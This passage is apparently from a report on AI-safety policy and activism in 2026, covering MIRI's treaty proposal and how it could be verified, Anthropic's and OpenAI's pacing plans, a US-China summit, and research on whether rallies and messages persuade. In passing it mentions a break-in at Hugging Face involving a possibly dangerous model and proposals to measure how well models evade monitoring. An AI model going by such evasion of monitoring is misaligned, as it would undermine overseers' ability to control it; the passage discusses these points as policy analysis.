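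The halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of solving their problems over several years and experts agreed that the methods worked. Some people hope that AI could do most of this research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to use.

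### Secret projects

Scher admits that catching cheats would be hard. He expects inspectors to find large data centres but is unsure about small ones. Before the inspectors arrived, the United States and China could each hide some chips and assign a few leading scientists to a secret project. He and his colleagues argue that inspectors could combine many clues, including sales records, electricity use and whistleblower reports. Any country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

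Secret research would be harder to detect than a secret data centre because it leaves little physical trace. In 2025 Scher found it reassuring that few people were involved, perhaps one or two thousand technical staff at the leading AI companies, or 100,000 under a broad definition. But he warned that counting people would be much less useful once AI did most of the research. That may happen soon. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had been advancing faster mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

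The rules on inference are also out of date. The treaty leaves existing models running because, as far as Scher knew in 2025, nobody had trained a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues say that if someone trained one, inspectors would also have to control how people used it, which would be more intrusive. After the break-in at Hugging Face, negotiators could no longer assume that every existing model was safe to leave running.

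### Better training methods and Kaplan's figures

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single invention can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have reduced it by a factor of 7.2.

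In December 2026, Anthropic published new evidence on this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes data on how the company trains its models. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

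The figures are a serious problem for laws that use a threshold of 10^26, as the Massachusetts Senate's bill does. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on that number alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

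MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower than the Massachusetts threshold, so it would still prevent much of this training. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would be 50 times over the limit. But the treaty is supposed to last for decades, and if methods kept improving threefold each year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^24, which is MIRI's limit, in a little over four years.

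More efficient training would also help secret projects. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 116 days, using roughly as much power as 1,000 homes. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute (*backslashN's Shortform*). Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models might not include the strongest ones. He guessed that one of these, Fable 5.0, had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that a developer would need 10^26 to match it even with newer methods.

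If Nesov's guess is right, inspectors would have more time, but the problem would remain. Scher and colleagues included the research ban to stop methods from improving. The compute limit can last only if that ban works, and Scher considers the ban one of the hardest parts to verify. Scher and colleagues also argue for signing soon, before chips spread further and methods improve.

### Whether either government would sign

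Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept such a treaty. They expect that to change if leaders come to understand the risk. They also propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. This would help with the problem in the table, because each country could see whether the other had kept a small promise before making a larger one.

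Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would mean the United States giving up its technological lead, while China would be leaving a race it was losing. Chinese calls for cooperation are therefore weak evidence that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

The United States could show that it was serious by pausing first. Lifland (2026) recommends this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Unlike an unconditional pause, this plan would not let China count on racing alone. A long pause would still be risky if the American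 lead were only a few months.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a halt of several decades could lead to a great many preventable deaths. The treaty would allow people to keep using existing models and to build specialised ones, so some medical progress from AI would continue. But Scher and colleagues accept that the world would give up some beneficial capabilities.

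They consider this worthwhile because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand could reasonably prefer the cures. But if extinction also meant losing every future generation, even a chance much smaller than 10 per cent would justify a long delay.

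Another objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers. They would gather chips into monitored facilities, decide who could train models and keep track of researchers. An authoritarian government could misuse these powers, and even a democratic one might be reluctant to give them up. Scher and colleagues recommend narrow legal authority, openness and control shared between countries.

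They also argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and if it built a misaligned one, nobody would. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but if it is decades away or impossible, people would live under the new surveillance for little protection.

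### Amodei's plan

On November 30, sixteen days after the march, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan for slowing AI development without stopping it. Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

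Amodei proposes a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as he proposed in September. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. States could still pass stricter rules in most areas.

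The most novel part is a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. A company that had developed a significantly stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before the company used it to help build the next one.

Lifland supports the waiting period but estimates that it would gain little time. Even if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts. Anthropic had promised to try a 14-day wait of its own and to delay one large training run by six weeks. Lifland expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by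 only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

Their main disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would also require an international deal. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that careful work can make AI safe enough but doesn't really argue for it. The criticism is fair, since so much of Amodei's case against a pause depends on that claim. However, Lifland doesn't know how long the work will take either. A law like Amodei's would be useful under both views because it would let a government stop a project that looked unsafe.

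### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. The companies could then build superintelligence in stages, whereas the marchers wanted them not to build it at all. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh, because a limit that moves only when a company has proved its safeguards could stop development for a long time, though only if someone other than the company judged the proof.

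The limits also need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Perplexity also falls when a company finds a better way to train on text, an improvement that compute limits miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee calls it much better than compute alone for this reason.

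However, perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan compared three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capabilities index. According to Radar Digital, he warned that a limit on perplexity alone could lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

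In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much such a limit on perplexity would slow AI progress. Among models that anyone can download, models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did overall. If that held for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer so neatly, especially if companies concentrated on methods the limit still allowed.

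Anthropic would combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. MIRI's compute limit covers all stages of training, so a company could not avoid it by moving work into reinforcement learning.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). He had made a similar charge in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies at that time. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

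The charge has some merit, because a rich company can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, also objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting Amodei shape it while Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf would give Amodei less power, which is compatible with adopting some of Amodei's rules.

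Some details of Anthropic's position do not fit the charge well. McCandlish expected a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm, and wants regulation in addition to it. That seems right for catastrophes, since a court can make a company pay only after the damage is done, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

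Sacks's charge is a weak argument against the treaty, because a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would stop Anthropic's next frontier model along with everyone else's. The ban could still benefit the companies that already have the best models, since no competitor could legally train a better one, but those companies would also lose the future products that much of their value depends on.

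### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, five days after the march, and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They did not agree to stop the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would not limit how powerful either country's models became.

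The Chinese state news agency Xinhua presented the meeting as part of Xi's effort to keep relations between the two countries on the right course (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi also asked for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Trump's opposition to global regulation leaves some room for a bilateral deal, but MIRI's treaty would need both countries to enforce the rules worldwide, which is much closer to what Trump rejected.

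Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed how to define it. In September, the White House had said the two agreed to use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Their conversation in Shenzhen may therefore have been about AI in general rather than the future systems the marchers wanted to ban.

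The safety channel they agreed on in September, which Amodei describes as a hotline for reporting incidents, resembles the early steps in MIRI's staged plan. A country that reports its own accidents gives the other some reason to trust it, and neither gives up much by doing so. But Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved despite the friendly tone, and the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The restrictions could also make a treaty harder to negotiate, because China would be asked to show its chips to inspectors from a country that was trying to limit how many it had.

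## The chant workshop and the evidence on whether rallies persuade

Within nine days of the Boston rally, Jason Fantl ran a one-hour workshop to find better chants. Eight AI safety researchers met in a small room. Fantl gave a short talk on the theory of rallies, and the group made up some chants, then tried these and others from recent AI rallies. They learned each chant on the spot, as people in a crowd do, repeated it four to six times, and had 30 seconds to score it for ease, fun and message.

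According to Fantl and Riggs, rhyme helped, and chants set to familiar tunes such as "YMCA" and "Old MacDonald" were the most fun. The group wanted more clapping and stomping, and concluded that campaigners should drop technical terms such as RSI (recursive self-improvement) if they want people outside AI safety to understand them.

Yet the chant that people kept singing afterwards was "Ban RSI", to the tune of "YMCA", and they invented arm movements for it. The jargon probably helps the song work, because the crowd spells out the letters as in the original. But a passer-by wouldn't learn what the singers wanted to ban.

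One participant later wrote verses that make the demand clearer. In them, the participant asks Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to stop, and asks Congress to write rules and pause development until someone works out how to align AI. The verses do not mention Trump, Xi or a treaty, so the song would have suited the October walkout better than the treaty march.

### What eight scores can show

All the raters worked in AI safety, so a high score for message means only that specialists approved of the message. Fantl and Riggs acknowledge that they should probably have also scored how outsiders would receive each chant. The scores for ease and fun may be a better guide to how a general crowd would respond, since people can enjoy a tune without knowing about AI.

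Insiders may also prefer messages that don't appeal to other people. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, an attendee at a London protest liked the chant "Pause AI!" but thought adding "'Cause we don't wanna die!" made it even better. But surveys of the general public have found that extinction is one of the least effective themes.

The order of the chants could also have affected the scores. People may be shy at the start and hoarse by the end, which would favour chants in the middle whatever their words. A second group could test this by trying the chants in a different order. The raters also heard one another's enthusiasm, and some were scoring chants they had just helped to write.

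Eight people is a small sample. Suppose their scores for one chant have a standard deviation of 1 point, so they typically differ from the average by about a point. The standard error of the average is then 1/√8, or about 0.35 points. For a sample of eight, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.36 standard errors, or 0.84 points, either side of the average. If a chant averaged 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, the average among a large number of similar raters could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 4.3.

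Comparisons between chants are more precise than this suggests, because the same eight people scored all of them. Some people give higher scores than others across the board, but subtracting each person's score for one chant from their score for another removes that difference. For example, a rater who gives two chants 5 and 4 and a rater who gives them 3 and 2 both prefer the first chant by one point.

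For example, if the scores for two chants correlate at 0.7, the differences between them have a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.7)), or about 0.77 points. The interval for the average difference is then about ±0.65 points. If a separate group of eight had scored each chant, the interval would be about ±1.07 points.

Even so, a group that tried a dozen chants could make 66 such comparisons, and about three would look statistically significant by chance if all the chants were equally good. The workshop was a reasonable way to weed out chants that people could not learn or did not enjoy, but not a reliable way to pick the best of several good ones.

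Climate campaigners have tested their messages on outsiders. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment with Extinction Rebellion UK that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The researchers randomly assigned each user one version of an advertisement for a local climate event, to compare an urgent command with a polite invitation, or a picture of a protest with one of a flood. Organisers of AI rallies could test slogans in the same way.

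### Rain and the Tea Party

A better chant is of little use if rallies have no effect. Their effect is hard to measure because places with large protests usually have many people who already agree with the protesters. Those places might have voted the protesters' way without any protest.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get around this problem. On April 15, 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people across the United States attended rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement opposed to high taxes and government spending. Rain kept some people at home, but one wet day is unlikely to affect how a county votes in any other way. The researchers compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain with 2,170 that had less. They also accounted for how likely rain was in each county at that time of year, since wet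 regions might differ politically from dry ones.

They estimated that when an extra 0.1 per cent of the population protested (100 people in a county of 100,000), the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections rose by 1.9 percentage points. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis using rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and no date gave a cumulative effect as large.

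The estimate for each extra protester assumes that rain mattered only by reducing attendance. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain might also have made the rallies less inspiring for those who came, or affected press coverage. If so, they measured the effect of a rally's overall success, including its size and mood, but their evidence that dry weather helped the movement would still hold.

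They doubt that the rallies worked mainly by showing politicians what voters already thought. Rain on one day is not evidence of voters' opinions, so its influence should have faded as politicians got better information, but it showed no sign of fading. The effects were also very local. They think people met at the rallies and then organised together, and cite interviews in which Tea Party activists described founding local groups with people they had first met at protests.

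The chant workshop is a small example of this process, because attending one rally led people to meet again and prepare for the next. However, Boston already had a community of AI safety researchers, and Fantl and Riggs had gone with friends, so the rally may have created few new connections.

The Tea Party also had advantages that the AI protesters lacked. It held rallies in 542 counties. Average attendance was 815, not far below a rough estimate of the combined turnout at all the treaty marches on November 14. Its supporters could vote for Republicans in an election 19 months later. The Boston rally was eleven days after the 2026 midterms, and voters who wanted a treaty had no obvious party to support.

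### People who only read about a protest

Protests can also influence people who read about them. Researchers have studied this mostly in climate activism, especially with disruptive tactics. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to act, compared with moderate ones. People thought less of the activists but did not turn against the cause.

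Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in Britain on the effects of reading an article about such activism. People who read it were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's main problems and slightly more likely to support environmental policies. But fewer called themselves environmentalists, and neither their concern about climate change nor what they intended to do changed measurably.

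These results are mildly encouraging for confrontational groups such as Stop AI, though climate change was already a familiar issue and superintelligence is not. They are less encouraging for the Boston rally, which was apparently not disruptive. If no newspaper covered it, few people would have read about it.

### The 3.5 per cent rule

Some Massachusetts campaigners hope that numbers alone will be enough to bring political change. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, which advertised a workshop at MIT on September 25, invited people to join three campaigns: to pass Amendment 471, the Senate's strict rules for AI developers; to win public oversight of the state government's use of ChatGPT; and to make Representative Lori Trahan drop the bill that would override state AI laws. According to the invitation, action by 3.5 per cent of the population has "always led to serious political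 change".

Massachusetts has about 7.1 million people, so 3.5 per cent is roughly 250,000. That is about two and a half times the crowd organisers expected at Boston's No Kings rally in March. Nationally, 3.5 per cent is about 12 million people. Harvard Kennedy School estimates that 2 million to 4.8 million people took part in the No Kings protests of June 14, 2025, which were among the largest in American history. Even the higher figure is about 1.4 per cent of the US population.

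The rule comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow national leaders or create independent territory, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. None of the three Massachusetts campaigns is trying to bring down a government. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) calls the campaigns they studied "maximalist" and points out that the data depend on accounts of very different movements, in many languages and kinds of media.

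Chenoweth is more cautious than the workshop's invitation. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) presents the 3.5 per cent figure as a description of past movements at their peak, not necessarily a recipe for new ones. A movement that began in Bahrain in 2011 appears to have failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part, and most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5 per cent.

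A movement that can bring out one person in 28 usually has other strengths. Chenoweth lists momentum, organisation and strategic leadership, and says these often come before the large crowds. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, quotes Chenoweth's observation that mass participation is usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much wider support among people who stay at home. Filling Boston Common without that support might not have the same effect.

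The Massachusetts campaigns may need far fewer than 250,000 people. A few hundred constituents in the right districts might influence Trahan or the six negotiators, but the 3.5 per cent rule has no bearing on whether they would.

### Messages about extinction and closer dangers

Several recent studies have tested messages about AI on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 18 messages to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

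This method forces people to choose between messages, so it shows which are stronger but not whether any of them would get someone to a rally. Even a message about jobs might not. People in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw AI's threat to their own work as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British research group, studied willingness to act more directly in a randomised trial in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post about the trial, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, and anger was the only emotion that predicted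 action.

The studies' results differ on jobs, perhaps because the studies surveyed different countries or because a worrying message does not always make people act. Their results on extinction are consistent, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They argue that the antinuclear movement, the model for the October walkout, did not have this last problem because many people remembered bombed cities.

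A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the consultancy Engagious began testing messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that all the groups responded to a story that started with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the break-in and finally to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how much such a story would change public opinion, but the result suggests that campaigners can include extinction if they lead up to it.

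People who come to hear the full argument may respond differently from people who read a slogan. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The median estimate among all respondents after the event was 70 per cent.

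These figures are weak evidence about the wider public, because the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book. They suggest that a talk can persuade interested newcomers. A chant gives newcomers no argument to consider, so rally organisers might persuade more people by inviting passers-by to a talk than by improving the slogan.

Chants may be more useful for keeping supporters involved. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to speak up about climate change. The most consistently effective one stressed that people can achieve something together and that taking part feels good, and it increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. If AI campaigning works the same way, the workshop was right to score chants for fun, and "Ban RSI" might bring people back to the next rally even if passersby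 don't understand it.

### Polls and turnout

Polls show far more support for restricting AI than the size of the marches would suggest. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned an online survey of 1,004 likely American voters. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 per cent agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and controllably, while 9 per cent disagreed.

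The same survey asked people to choose between two visions of AI. Eighty per cent preferred the one with stronger oversight, and 10 per cent preferred the other. The wording favoured the first vision, which combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights and companies being held responsible for the harm they cause. The second described fast progress with few heavy rules, in which markets determine what works. Someone who cared only about children's safety would probably have picked the first, whatever they thought of frontier research.

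The question about superintelligence is closer to what the marchers wanted, but it omits possible drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or China continuing alone. People can also agree with it while expecting scientists to reach a consensus soon. The wording is a bigger reason for doubt than the margin of error, 4.7 percentage points, which is too small to explain such lopsided results.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed the development of AI's capabilities. This is good evidence of support for regulation, and it did not come from a campaign group. But respondents may have been thinking of stolen personal data, and accepting slower development doesn't mean they wanted it to stop.

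It is easy to tell a pollster that you favour a rule, and people who do may still care more about other things. In surveys in five countries in June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The surveys predate the Hugging Face break-in and the industry's own calls for a slowdown, so AI may rank higher now.

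For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation in late 2024. Among those who had not read a political statement first, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. Across the whole sample, almost 43 per cent said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject, but only about 3 per cent signed when given a link to it at the end of the survey.

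The researchers also randomly assigned some people to read a statement by a fictitious politician. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. Optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. The researchers contacted some of the same people again about two months later and found no lasting effect on policy preferences. The statements were about work and the economy, so a warning about extinction might have had a different effect, but the results give campaigners little reason to expect that one speech will get people who agree with them to act.

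Social Change Lab calls this problem a "mobilization gap" in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Opponents of data centres have had more success closing it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the about 300 people at PauseAI's February march in London with a small town in Pennsylvania, where more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre and the project was dropped. The residents could picture the building more easily than opponents of superintelligence can picture the danger.
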